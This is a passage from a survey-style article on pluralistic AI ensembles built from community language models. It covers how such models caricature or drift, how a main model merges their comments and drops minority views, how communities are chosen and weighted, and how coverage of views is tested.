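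Even where a survey exists, it may describe different people from those the model was trained to represent. The Republicans in the ANES sample are not the same population as Twitter users who follow at least two Republican politicians and no Democrats. A mismatch between the model's answers and the survey could come from the training or from the difference between the two groups.

The larger gap is that surveys don't test the reasons a model gives. In *Modular Pluralism*, a community model generates a comment of up to 512 tokens, and the main model builds on the comment's arguments. A survey can confirm that a community model's answers oppose a policy as often as its community's do, but not that its arguments match the community's reasons. To check that, someone would have to show the comments to community members and ask whether they endorse them.

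Training on survey answers does not remove the problem either. Jo's survey-trained model got worse at general-knowledge questions. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, concludes that this kind of fine-tuning erases variation between cultures.

### How community models go wrong

Caricature is the failure most likely to mislead a reader, because an exaggerated answer can seem more authentic than an accurate one. For Anthony Fauci, the Republican model's most likely completion was "liar", with a probability of only 3 per cent, while "hero" had 2 per cent. In the survey, Republicans gave Fauci an average rating of 58 out of 100, higher than anyone else on the list except Donald Trump and Mike Pence. A system that always takes the most likely next word would answer "liar" every time, even though Republicans' opinion was mixed but fairly warm. *Modular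 Pluralism* takes the most likely word by default, but samples at random to produce varied comments.

The training data can have the same effect. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models on each group's majority answer to survey questions and acknowledges that this leaves out disagreement within the group. A model trained this way would learn the same answer whether 55 or 95 per cent of the group chose it.

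Prompted models also exaggerate. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) simulated real users who discussed the 2024 US election and found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. According to the paper, giving a model more information about a user may make the exaggeration worse. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), some models generated social circles for Democrats and Republicans that were more separate than those people report in the ANES survey. Comparing the gap between two models with the gap in survey answers, as suggested earlier, would reveal such exaggeration.

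Toxic style is a different problem because the model may be copying its community accurately. Chu and colleagues found that for most communities, their fine-tuned models matched the toxicity of the real tweets more closely than prompted models did. They aimed for this match because they wanted to study harmful communities, but few people would want it in an assistant.

Filtering out toxic posts before training can backfire. In the same study, the most toxic tweets came from the community that opposes eating disorders and diet culture. When the researchers gave the models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, the answers from that community's model indicated a low risk, while those from the model of the community promoting eating disorders indicated the highest. A toxicity filter would have removed the most text from people who were angry about a real harm. It's probably better to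 keep the opinions and have the main model rewrite them politely, although harmful advice in polite language would still need a separate check.

Fine-tuning on non-toxic data doesn't guarantee non-toxic outputs, either. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that outside developers had fine-tuned for other languages. A German version produced fewer toxic outputs than the original, and a Chinese version produced more. The designer therefore has to measure the model's toxicity after training.

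A community model can also revert to the views and habits of the checkpoint it was trained from. Feng and colleagues found that most of the political shifts from their partisan training were small. The large exception was RoBERTa trained on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. In *Modular Pluralism*, a sample output from one community model describes putting an injured animal out of its misery as "a complex and emotional" situation, then goes through "on the one hand" and "on the other hand", in the style of an assistant. The light training may be part of the reason, as Jo used learning rates 50 to 100 times higher. The designer can check for reversion by putting the same questions to the untouched checkpoint. If its answers are hard to tell apart from the community model's, the community model adds nothing to the ensemble.

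Finally, the corpus goes out of date. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2022 that Fauci had become much more divisive on Twitter since the April 2020 survey, so their Republican model was already outdated on one of its own test items. An outdated model's answers are still fluent, so they don't reveal the problem. The designer can easily check for it by comparing the model's average loss per token on the community's newest posts with its loss on older posts kept out of training. If the new posts are clearly harder to predict, the community has moved on to new subjects or new language. A change of opinion expressed in the same words may barely affect the loss, so the designer also needs to repeat the survey comparison whenever new survey answers come out.

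## Combining separate answers into one

*Modular Pluralism* combines the comments of its community models into one reply. For every kind of pluralism, it first sends the question *q* to each of its *k* community models, and model *i* writes a comment *m_i*. Unlike the members of a multi-agent debate, the community models never see one another's comments. Only the main model reads them, and it uses them differently for each kind of pluralism.

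### Three ways to use the comments

For an Overton answer, the main model reads all the comments at once. The system joins them to the question and adds a short instruction: "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." The main model must then summarise several documents in one coherent text. The instruction doesn't mention that the passages come from models of different communities, and it doesn't require the main model to include every passage or name the source of any view.

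For a steerable answer, the user names an attribute, such as a value or a demographic group. The main model gets the comments with the question "Which of the following comments best reflect", followed by the attribute. It picks one comment and bases its answer on that comment alone. It has to pick one even if none fits, for example when a user asks for a Buddhist view and the pool contains only six models of American politics.

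The main model seems to do better when it reads the community models' comments before choosing among them. For comparison, the researchers had it pick a community model from a short description, before that model had written anything. The test gave ChatGPT a situation and a value, and asked whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. ChatGPT was right 73.0 per cent of the time when it chose among finished comments and 45.5 per cent when it chose from descriptions. It scored 60.0 per cent with no community models, so choosing from descriptions was worse than not using them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the prompt for the version with finished comments also told the model to comment with respect to the value.

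For a distributional answer, the question needs a fixed set of options. The main model reads the question with one comment at a time, and the system records the probability it gives each option. This produces one distribution *d_i* per comment, and the system averages them:

$$d \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, d_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

The weights are equal by default, but the designer can set each *w_i* to the share of the population that community *i* represents, such as the proportion of registered voters who are Democrats. This mode works only if the main model's provider reveals the model's probabilities, while the other two modes need only text.

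Each *d_i* is the main model's answer after reading a community model's comment, not the community model's own answer. If the comments barely change the main model's answers, all the distributions, and therefore their average, will be close to its default answer.

### A worked example

Suppose three communities produce these probabilities for a survey question with two options:

| Community | Weight | Agree | Disagree |
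|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The combined probability of "agree" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.64. The probability of "disagree" is 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.36. The ensemble's answer is therefore *P* = (0.64, 0.36).

Now suppose that a real survey found *Q* = (0.60, 0.40). To get the Jensen-Shannon distance between them, first take the midpoint of the two distributions, *M* = (0.62, 0.38). Then measure how far each one is from the midpoint, here with logarithms to base 2:

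$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = 0.64\log_2\tfrac{0.64}{0.62} + 0.36\log_2\tfrac{0.36}{0.38} = 0.02931 - 0.02808 = 0.00123$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M) = 0.60\log_2\tfrac{0.60}{0.62} + 0.40\log_2\tfrac{0.40}{0.38} = -0.02838 + 0.02960 = 0.00122$$

The distance is the square root of the average of these two numbers:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.00123 + 0.00122)} \approx 0.035$$

With base 2, the distance reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions give no probability to the same option. An ensemble that predicted 90 per cent agreement would be at a distance of 0.30 from the same survey. Equal weights would have given (0.533, 0.467) and a distance of 0.057, so the choice of weights matters even in this small case.

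The distance also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the distance in the example would be 0.029 instead of 0.035. *Modular Pluralism* doesn't state which base it uses, so its distances are safe to compare with one another but not with those in other papers.

The average doesn't show who disagrees with whom, just as the overall split didn't in the earlier example of the two swapped groups. Three communities that each split 64 to 36 would produce the same *d* as the three in the table.

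### How much of the comments survives

In the Overton mode, the final answer depends on how well the main model summarizes the comments. *Modular Pluralism* checked this with an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It compared every comment with every sentence of the final answer. A comment counted as reflected if it implied at least one sentence, and a sentence counted as new if no comment implied it.

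On average, the final answers reflected 51.2 per cent of the comments, and 33.8 per cent of the answers' sentences were new. The main models used comments from the Reddit-based members more often than those from the news-based members (57.7 against 44.7 per cent). The researchers suspect this is because views on social media are more unusual. They found no significant bias against the left, centre or right. ChatGPT and Llama 3 8B, the stronger main models, reflected more of the comments than the others did and added more material of their own.

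Requiring only one matching sentence is a lenient test, as the example about taking down 4chan shows. One community model wrote that people had used the forum to crowdsource solutions during natural disasters, and that the relevant authorities should decide its fate through established legal procedures. Another suggested that online communities could make the space safer themselves. The final answer left out all of these points. Both comments would probably still count as reflected, because both also mention the forum's harmful content, which the answer covers.

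The method can err in the other direction too. A sentence that weighs free speech against harassment may draw on two comments without following from either, and the classifier would then count it as new. Results also depend heavily on the choice of classifier. When the researchers used a different entailment model to measure value coverage, the score for ChatGPT with the six political models rose from 0.290 to 0.549. The 51.2 per cent figure therefore suggests that a lot gets lost, but it is not a precise rate.

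A reader of the final answer can't see any of this. An answer that omits one community's comment is as fluent as a complete one and usually still has arguments on both sides. Readers who hold the missing view may notice the omission, but those who have never encountered it have no reason to look for it. Readers also can't tell which sentences the main model added itself.

The omissions can affect what people believe. In an experiment on four publicly debated topics, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who read an AI summary ended up closer to its stance than people who saw none. Their policy support and intentions shifted in the same direction.

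### Do minority views disappear first?

Recent studies of model-written summaries suggest that models are most likely to omit rare views. The main model's omissions may therefore not even out across communities over many questions the way random omissions would.

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions separately. Grok 4.6 then merged each set of three answers, either in one step or by first writing structured notes and then composing the answer from them. Another model scored all the answers against a detailed checklist for each question. The table gives the percentage of checklist points that remained after merging.

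| Point made by | Merged in one step | Merged from notes |
|---|---|---|
| All three models | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Two models | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| One model | 43.7 | 51.1 |

The one-step version is close to what *Modular Pluralism* does for an Overton answer. Even with strong 2026 models, more than half of the points made by only one member disappeared. Some of these losses may have been justified, since the questions were factual and a point that only one model makes may be wrong. In one case, any ranking of insurers that wasn't based on a comparison of their policy wording was deliberately left out of the notes. On a question of values, however, a view isn't less accurate because only one community holds it.

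The same pattern appears with real people's opinions, although the effect is smaller. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' written opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes their lives. Each person also said whether they thought most of the country would disagree with them. Several language models summarised the opinions, and a model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

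People who thought they were in the minority got scores up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The researchers then used text analysis to pick out opinions with unusual content. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while random groups of the same sizes differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10 per cent.

These gaps are consistent but modest, and the scoring model agrees only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48). Compressing 1,000 opinions also creates far more pressure to drop some than combining six comments does, so the figures may not apply to an ensemble.

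Some views are lost when comments are selected, before any summarising starts. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that selects comments from across Reddit and combines them into one reply. They ran 10,000 questions three times each. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 per cent of the comments in the discussions the tool retrieved, but only 0.53 per cent of those it selected.

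The tool also dropped most of the commenters' first-person wording. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the words in the comments it quoted, but 0.06 per cent of those in its answers. In Reddit comments, these words show that a claim comes from someone's experience. Losing them matters less for an ensemble, because a community model has no experience to report even when it writes "I".

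Model-written summaries don't always narrow the range of views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used AI agents to simulate Swiss lawmakers discussing 12 projects that went to a popular vote. The resulting statements, of at most 200 tokens, generally covered more of the positions within a party than the party's own press release did. That is a low standard, though, since parties write press releases to look united. The positions also came from simulated lawmakers, so the result doesn't show that real ones would feel represented.

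### Ways to lose less

The simplest change is to choose the main model for its ability to merge answers. *Attention-MoA* (2026) tried several models in this role. The system scored 91.15 per cent for overall answer quality with Claude 4.5 Sonnet merging and 78.33 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini did well on the same benchmark by itself. These scores don't measure coverage of views, but they suggest that designers should test merging separately from answering.

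Another approach is to decide what the answer will contain before a model writes it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) did this for film reviews. A language model first turned each review into a list of verdicts on aspects such as plot and pacing. A formula then found the overall set of verdicts that disagreed least with the individual reviews, and a language model only had to put that set into words. Strong models such as GPT-5 could also merge the reviews while writing, but many smaller models did this badly. With the verdicts fixed in advance, weaker models came close to stronger ones.

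This makes the result more stable, but a poorly chosen formula can discard minority views. Suppose three critics praise a plot and two dislike it. "Good plot" conflicts with two reviews and "bad plot" with three, so a formula that picks the verdict with the fewest disagreements keeps "good plot" and drops the minority's verdict before the answer is written. For an Overton answer, this step should produce a list of positions and their holders rather than a compromise.

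Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, built a system that keeps such a list. It answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is law school worth it?" from about ten documents that disagree:

1. One model plans the topics to cover.
2. For each topic, a moderator model picks the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one.
3. A "speaker" model for each document answers its question with facts that support "yes" or "no".
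4. The system records every fact in an outline, along with its topic and document number.
5. A model writes the summary from the outline and cites the documents behind each sentence.

With GPT-4 in all the roles, the summaries' paragraphs scored 38 to 59 per cent higher on measures of coverage and balance than those of the best alternative methods. Users also found the summaries more balanced and no harder to read. However, the measures depend on which documents the summary cites, and a sentence can cite a document and still misstate its view. The speakers' "yes" and "no" labels were correct about 80 per cent of the time.

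A reviewer can also check an outline like this. The notes in the study by Wu and colleagues can be used in the same way, to see whether the model lost a point when it took the notes or when it wrote the answer.

A designer can also generate several summaries and keep the best. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) compared ways of summarising political views and found that ranking several candidates gave the best coverage and faithfulness. An ensemble could rank its candidates with the entailment check from *Modular Pluralism*, and write a new answer whenever a comment implies none of the answer's sentences.

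### One merged answer or several attributed ones

Instead of merging the members' comments, the system could show them side by side, each labeled with its community's name. *Agent-centric Information Access* (2025) asks whether factual questions should get one integrated answer while questions of opinion keep several viewpoints apart. Separate comments make omissions visible, because a reader who knows that the ensemble has six members can check that there are six comments.

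Separate answers also have drawbacks. Six full-length comments from *Modular Pluralism* could fill more than 2,000 words, much of it repetition. In the example about the injured animal, most of the six comments recommend compassion, and several suggest consulting a vet. Readers may also trust the labels too much, since a comment headed "right-leaning news" is one sample from one small model whose fidelity is untested.

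Studies of how people use AI advice give some support to keeping opinions separate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge whether AI-generated answers about research papers were correct. They were less accurate and less confident when the answer was a list or summary than when it was a single fact. Supporting information from a language model made people accept more of the lists and summaries and judge them less accurately.

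*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) showed people the opinions of several AI systems on tasks with a right answer, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. People relied more on the systems when they all agreed. When the systems disagreed, people were more likely to keep a correct first answer, but their decisions weren't always more accurate overall.

Users can like this format, at least for exploring a subject. In *AgentPanel* (2026), people asked a panel of AI agents their own research questions and rated the diversity of its answers 6.25 out of 7. They valued the panel more for the range of directions it offered than for any definitive answer. None of these three studies tested moral or political questions, where readers may react differently to a view they dislike.

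A merged answer suits someone who wants a quick overview of a debate, or a group that needs a single text to act on, but it involves a compromise. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing one statement for a group from the opinions of its members' AI agents. No method was best at both representing the members and giving a policymaker something concrete to work from. If the aim is the best single answer, choosing one may be better than blending. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), blended answers lost to a single model's answer 82 per cent of the time. That favours the steerable mode's approach of choosing one comment, but doing this for an Overton answer would leave out the other views.

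Attributed answers help people who need to know who objects and why. A health official planning a vaccination campaign, for example, would learn more from a religious community's own comment than from a statement that some people have concerns. Attributed answers also help anyone checking the ensemble.

For most users, the best format is probably a short merged answer that links each sentence to the comment behind it and marks the sentences that the main model added. Reddit Answers already links its quotations to their sources, but those links don't show readers the comments it left out. An ensemble has few enough members to list them all under the answer, including those whose comments the answer didn't use.

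## Who picks the communities and how much each counts

Someone has to decide which communities get a model and how much each one counts. These decisions can reverse an ensemble's answer even if no model in it changes, so it matters who makes them.

### Five possible deciders

The developer is the default choice. A company that builds the whole system can test how each new member affects it, and the public knows whom to hold responsible. OpenAI already has this role for its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company revises the spec as it learns from real-world use and public feedback. The objection is that one firm would then decide whose views count for users worldwide. OpenAI accepts the principle behind this objection in *Collective alignment* (2025), which states that no single person or institution should define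 ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or the operator of a forum, usually knows its users and their questions better than the developer does. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a tool that lets whoever deploys a content filter choose which groups count and how much. They warn that an organisation could leave out a relevant group, on purpose or by accident, and that a platform could blame its "jury" for decisions that are its own responsibility.

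Letting users choose respects their judgement and fits what companies already promise. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's emphasis on "user and developer control", within limits meant to prevent harm. User choice works well for someone who wants to hear from a particular group. But a user who wants the full range of views can't request a community they've never heard of, and many people would probably pick communities that agree with them.

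The communities could also decide for themselves. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to shape AI behaviour. Moats and Ganguly reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025). One team, Ubuntu-AI, worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each output to the artists whose work it drew on, so they could be credited and paid. It was the only team that tried to give an affected community some ownership of what the model produced.

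Communities also notice problems that outsiders miss. Moats and Ganguly expected teachers in a small focus group in Kolkata to complain about Western examples in AI-written quizzes. The teachers didn't mind the examples, but one worried that students across the country would learn to predict the questions. However, a community's members rarely all agree, so under community control its leaders or most active members would decide for everyone else. Communities would also struggle to agree on how much each should count, because each has a reason to ask for more weight.

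A representative panel avoids self-appointed spokespeople because its members are chosen at random. In the closest real example, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide in 2025 about how its models should behave. OpenAI found that respondents largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed some parts where they didn't.

However, larger groups tend to outvote small ones on panels. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a community that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population would have about five members. Panels may also lack power. OpenAI described its 2023 projects as non-binding, and Moats and Ganguly quote a critic, Marci Harris, who called participation with nothing at stake "market research". The 2025 survey led to changes, but the company still decided which ones to make.

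None of these deciders seems good enough alone. A more workable arrangement would have a panel set general rules, each community review its own model, and the deploying organisation publish weights suited to its subject. The developer would still run the process and so keep some of its power.

In the published systems, researchers made the choices, largely by using whatever data already existed. *Modular Pluralism* used existing data and acknowledges that gathering community text on a large scale could be difficult. It doesn't report asking any community whether its members wanted a model or accepted the one built for them. Gordon and colleagues also used an existing dataset, so people could choose jurors only by the characteristics recorded in it, such as gender, race and political affiliation.

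### What the weights do

In the earlier worked example of a distributional answer, communities A, B and C had "agree" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Their average was 0.64 when weighted by population share (0.5, 0.2 and 0.3) and about 0.53 when weighted equally.

Now suppose that the designer splits community A in half and trains a model on each half, and that the two models turn out identical. Nobody's opinion has changed. But if every model has equal weight, agreement rises to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. Further copies push it higher:

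| Number of models for A | Agreement with equal weight per model | Agreement with population shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.640 |

The last column stays the same because A's models share a total weight of 0.5. If every model had equal weight, a community could gain influence by submitting several models under different names. A community can also gain influence by accident, since those that post a lot are the easiest to split into several models.

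The remedy is to weight communities instead of models, but someone still has to judge what counts as one community. Two Protestant denominations might deserve separate weights on a question about baptism but a shared weight on a question about taxes.

An Overton answer has no numerical weights, but the main model is probably more likely to keep a point if two copies of a community's model make it. In the earlier comparison of merged research answers, points that several models made survived merging far more often than points that only one made.

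How much each community should count depends on what the answer is for. An answer meant to show the range of views should weight communities equally, because a view belongs in it however many people hold it. A forecast of a population's opinion should weight communities by their share of that population.

Equal weights and population weights can each misrepresent a small group when used for the wrong purpose. Suppose that a community makes up 2 per cent of the population and 90 per cent of its members agree with a proposal, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. The true level of agreement is 31.2 per cent. If the community's model is one of six with equal weight and the other five all give 30 per cent, the ensemble forecasts 40 per cent. Weighting by population share makes the forecast correct, but the community moves it by only 1.2 points, and a reader could not tell that its members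 think differently.

Giving each community equal representation can also suggest that each view has equal support. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each answer has, but note that models at the time did this badly. An ensemble could avoid this problem by taking the figures from a survey.

It isn't always clear which population the groups' shares should come from. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the population would be for a general assistant like ChatGPT, and the answer may change with the question. Wu and Bodhwani's formula for combining groups lets each group's weight vary by question. Fixed weights are justified only if the definition of the population and the sampling method allow them. A system that forecasts the views of registered voters on one question and of parents on the next needs two sets of weights.

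### Jury learning

A system can predict how individual people would judge something and count the predictions as votes, instead of averaging whole communities. Gordon and colleagues did this to decide whether online comments are toxic. Their dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model predicts the rating each person in the pool would give a new comment, whereas a conventional classifier gives one prediction for everybody. It bases each prediction on the comment's text, the groups the person belongs to and the person's past ratings.

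Whoever deploys the filter allots the seats on a jury, typically twelve, by characteristics such as race, gender or politics. The system then fills the seats with randomly chosen people who match, and does this 100 times. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

The predictions were off from people's real ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so group information accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Ensembles that use one model per group may therefore miss much of the predictable disagreement, because it was between individuals.

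To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for a hypothetical platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The original raters were 74 per cent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-White people, and their verdicts differed from the conventional classifier's on about 14 per cent of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive, with pairs of raters disagreeing about them 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other comments.

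The 14 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors. The comparison changed the prediction model as well as the jury's make-up, and the new model was more accurate even when the jurors were the people who had rated the comment. Running the new model with the dataset's original mix of raters would show how much the choice of jurors contributed.

The tool can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, and a designer could apply the same check to an ensemble's weights. In the example with communities A, B and C, moving 0.2 of the weight from A to B cuts agreement from 64 to 50 per cent. If the estimates of the communities' sizes could be that far off, the designer shouldn't report that a majority agrees.

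### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, combined predicted votes with real ones. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and helps a small group find a statement that its members can endorse. It works in four steps:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
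2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, with every participant counting equally, to select the drafts that the group will see.
4. The participants rank those drafts and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the group votes again.

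The voting rule has a property called independence of clones, which stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three nearly identical drafts get 20 per cent of first choices each and a different one gets 40 per cent. If only first choices counted, the different draft would win, even though 60 per cent of the group preferred the message the other three share. But this property covers only drafts, so a community could still gain influence through duplicate models, since each would cast its own vote.

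The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine can beat professional mediators.

The analysis of minority views is more relevant to ensembles. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority position, and the first statements gave minority opinions a matching weight of 0.29. After participants criticised the statements, the weight in the revised versions rose to 0.36, so the chance to object gave minorities somewhat more influence than their numbers alone would have. An ensemble could copy this by letting each member criticise the merged answer before the user sees it.

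People's own positions, however, tended to move toward the majority, so a process can give a minority a fair place in the text even as fewer people hold its view. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that the model may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would make their simulated votes less likely to reflect what they want. The paper also notes that the system prevented exact repeats among the drafts but had no mechanism to make them cover the range of opinions, and fair voting can't help a group if no draft expresses its view.

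The people in these experiments could correct a wrong prediction by voting themselves. An ensemble of community models has no human participants, so nobody is there to notice when a model votes against its community's wishes. Some critics want even more human involvement than the experiments allowed. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

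The choice of rule can also protect minorities directly. Researchers tried several ways of scoring statements in an earlier version of the machine, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. This gives a lone dissenter great influence, but any method based on strength of feeling also rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings reduce that problem because they record only the order of people's preferences.

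### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses predicted voters to choose among an AI system's possible answers, and adds new voters as a society's values change. Each juror is a personalised reward model, which scores answers as one particular person would. The score that person *n* gives to answer *y* is

$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\,v_k(y)$$

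Here the *v_k* are a small set of scoring functions that all jurors share, and the *w_{n,k}* show how much person *n* cares about each one. The system learns the shared functions once, from a large dataset, so adding a juror requires only a few new weights. Freedman estimated these from 20 comparisons between pairs of answers. The jurors rank the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner.

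Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting by hand how much each group tended to value six moral concerns, including care, equality and authority. Juries of 30 voted on answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under every rule in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions.

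On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that rely on first-choice votes picked the 16th-century jury's favourite most often, while the two that use the whole ranking picked the 20th-century jury's favourite most often. The jurors' opinions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the voting rule.

These results come from invented people and only three questions, so they can't show how often the choice of rule would matter in practice. But they show that giving every juror one vote doesn't determine how much each view counts. The same issue arises with conventional assistants. Freedman cites a proof that standard preference training implicitly uses the Borda count, one of the four rules, which can give minority preferences too little weight.

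To keep the jury up to date, Freedman suggests using only jurors recruited in the last ω rounds. If a population's values shift by at most δ between rounds, including jurors from the earlier of these rounds adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the current population. A larger ω gives a larger and more reliable jury, but one that lags further behind the population.

### Keeping communities out

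A system that is open to new communities has to decide whether to refuse any. *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful fringe communities may also seek representation, and that someone could train a model on hateful posts and add it to the pool. It proposes ensuring that no community model is "specially engineered for malicious purposes". But this tests the builder's intentions, so an accurate model of a hateful forum would pass if it were built without malice.

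Another possible rule, suggested by Sorensen and colleagues, is to poll people on which answers are reasonable and set a minimum level of support. This would at least be transparent, but popularity is a poor guide to harm. A 5 per cent threshold would admit a hateful view held by 10 per cent of people but exclude the harmless beliefs of a religious group that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

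Sorensen and colleagues also allow for restrictions imposed from above, for example on safety grounds. The designer could apply these to single comments, so that a community keeps its model but the system drops a comment that threatens someone. This is the least drastic rule, but it needs a definition of harm, and people on opposite sides of a question like abortion disagree about what counts as harm. Judging comments by tone doesn't solve this, because the angriest posts can come from people who oppose a harm, as an earlier example showed.

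Procedural rules concern how an exclusion happens. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so people can contest it. They compare this to the Batson challenge in American courts, where a party can object that the other side removed a juror on improper grounds. Someone would still have to rule on each objection.

Tessler and colleagues largely avoided the problem by vetting their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. They acknowledge that if participants' opinions are harmful or ill-informed, the group statement may be too. An ensemble meant for contested questions can't rely on this kind of vetting, because it would exclude the most contested ones.

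Every one of these rules brings back a central judgement about what is reasonable, which an ensemble was supposed to avoid. Sorensen and colleagues concede that choosing which viewpoints a model may adopt can be subjective or arbitrary. The alternatives also involve such a judgement. Admitting everyone is a choice too, and it includes hateful groups. Leaving the choice to the available data hides it, whereas people can at least challenge a published rule. The raters for the conventional toxicity filter were 74 per cent White, and they determined what it removed, although nobody deliberately chose that make-up.

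The rule should also depend on what the answer is for. When the system gives advice, it shouldn't include a view just because many people hold it. But a forecast of public opinion has to include hateful views in proportion to their real support, or it will misstate the support for other views too. If 10 per cent of people hold a hateful view and the system leaves those people out, a position with 45 per cent support will appear to have 50.

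## Testing whether the ensemble covers more views

An ensemble takes more work to build and more computing power to run than a single model, so its answers should include views that the main model alone would leave out. *Modular Pluralism* reports that they do, by a wide margin. But when Shetty and colleagues ran the same system on health questions in 2025, a plain prompt asking for diverse views did better than the ensemble with every aligned main model. Both studies used the same kind of test, so how to interpret their results depends heavily on what that test measures.

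### Coverage and validity

Let $\mathcal{O}_H$ be the set of views that people hold on a question and $\mathcal{O}_M$ the set of views in a model's response. Wu and Bodhwani separate two qualities of the response:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}$$

Coverage is the share of people's views that the response includes. Validity is the share of the response's views that people actually hold.

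Suppose people hold five different views on a vaccine mandate. One response gives four views, three of which are among the five, so its coverage is 3/5 = 0.60 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. A longer response gives twelve views, including four of the five, so its coverage is 4/5 = 0.80 but its validity is only 4/12 = 0.33. A test of coverage alone would score the longer response higher, even though eight of its twelve views are ones nobody holds.

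The main comparisons of ensembles with single models measure coverage but not validity. This could inflate an ensemble's score, since a community model can write a fluent argument that no member of its community would make, and a coverage test doesn't penalize such arguments. It could equally inflate the score of a single model told to list as many perspectives as possible.

### Scoring against a reference list

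The easiest test to run measures value coverage, as in the earlier comparison of different sets of communities. For each value on a reference list, an entailment model checks whether the sentences in a response imply it.

*Modular Pluralism* and the health study both took their lists from Value Kaleidoscope, where a language model wrote them and people reviewed them. Reviewers can reject an entry that makes no sense, but they are less likely to notice a view that the model never wrote down. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that the lists may lean toward the values of majority groups. They also searched 31,028 situations for entries that repeat one another and found some in 16,123. In one case, the same objection about property rights appeared as both a legal perspective and a moral perspective, so a response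 that raises it gets credit twice.

Longer responses tend to score higher, because each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model to cover more views. Without a separate reward for keeping the perspectives distinct, its responses kept getting longer. With that reward, the length levelled off and coverage was no lower.

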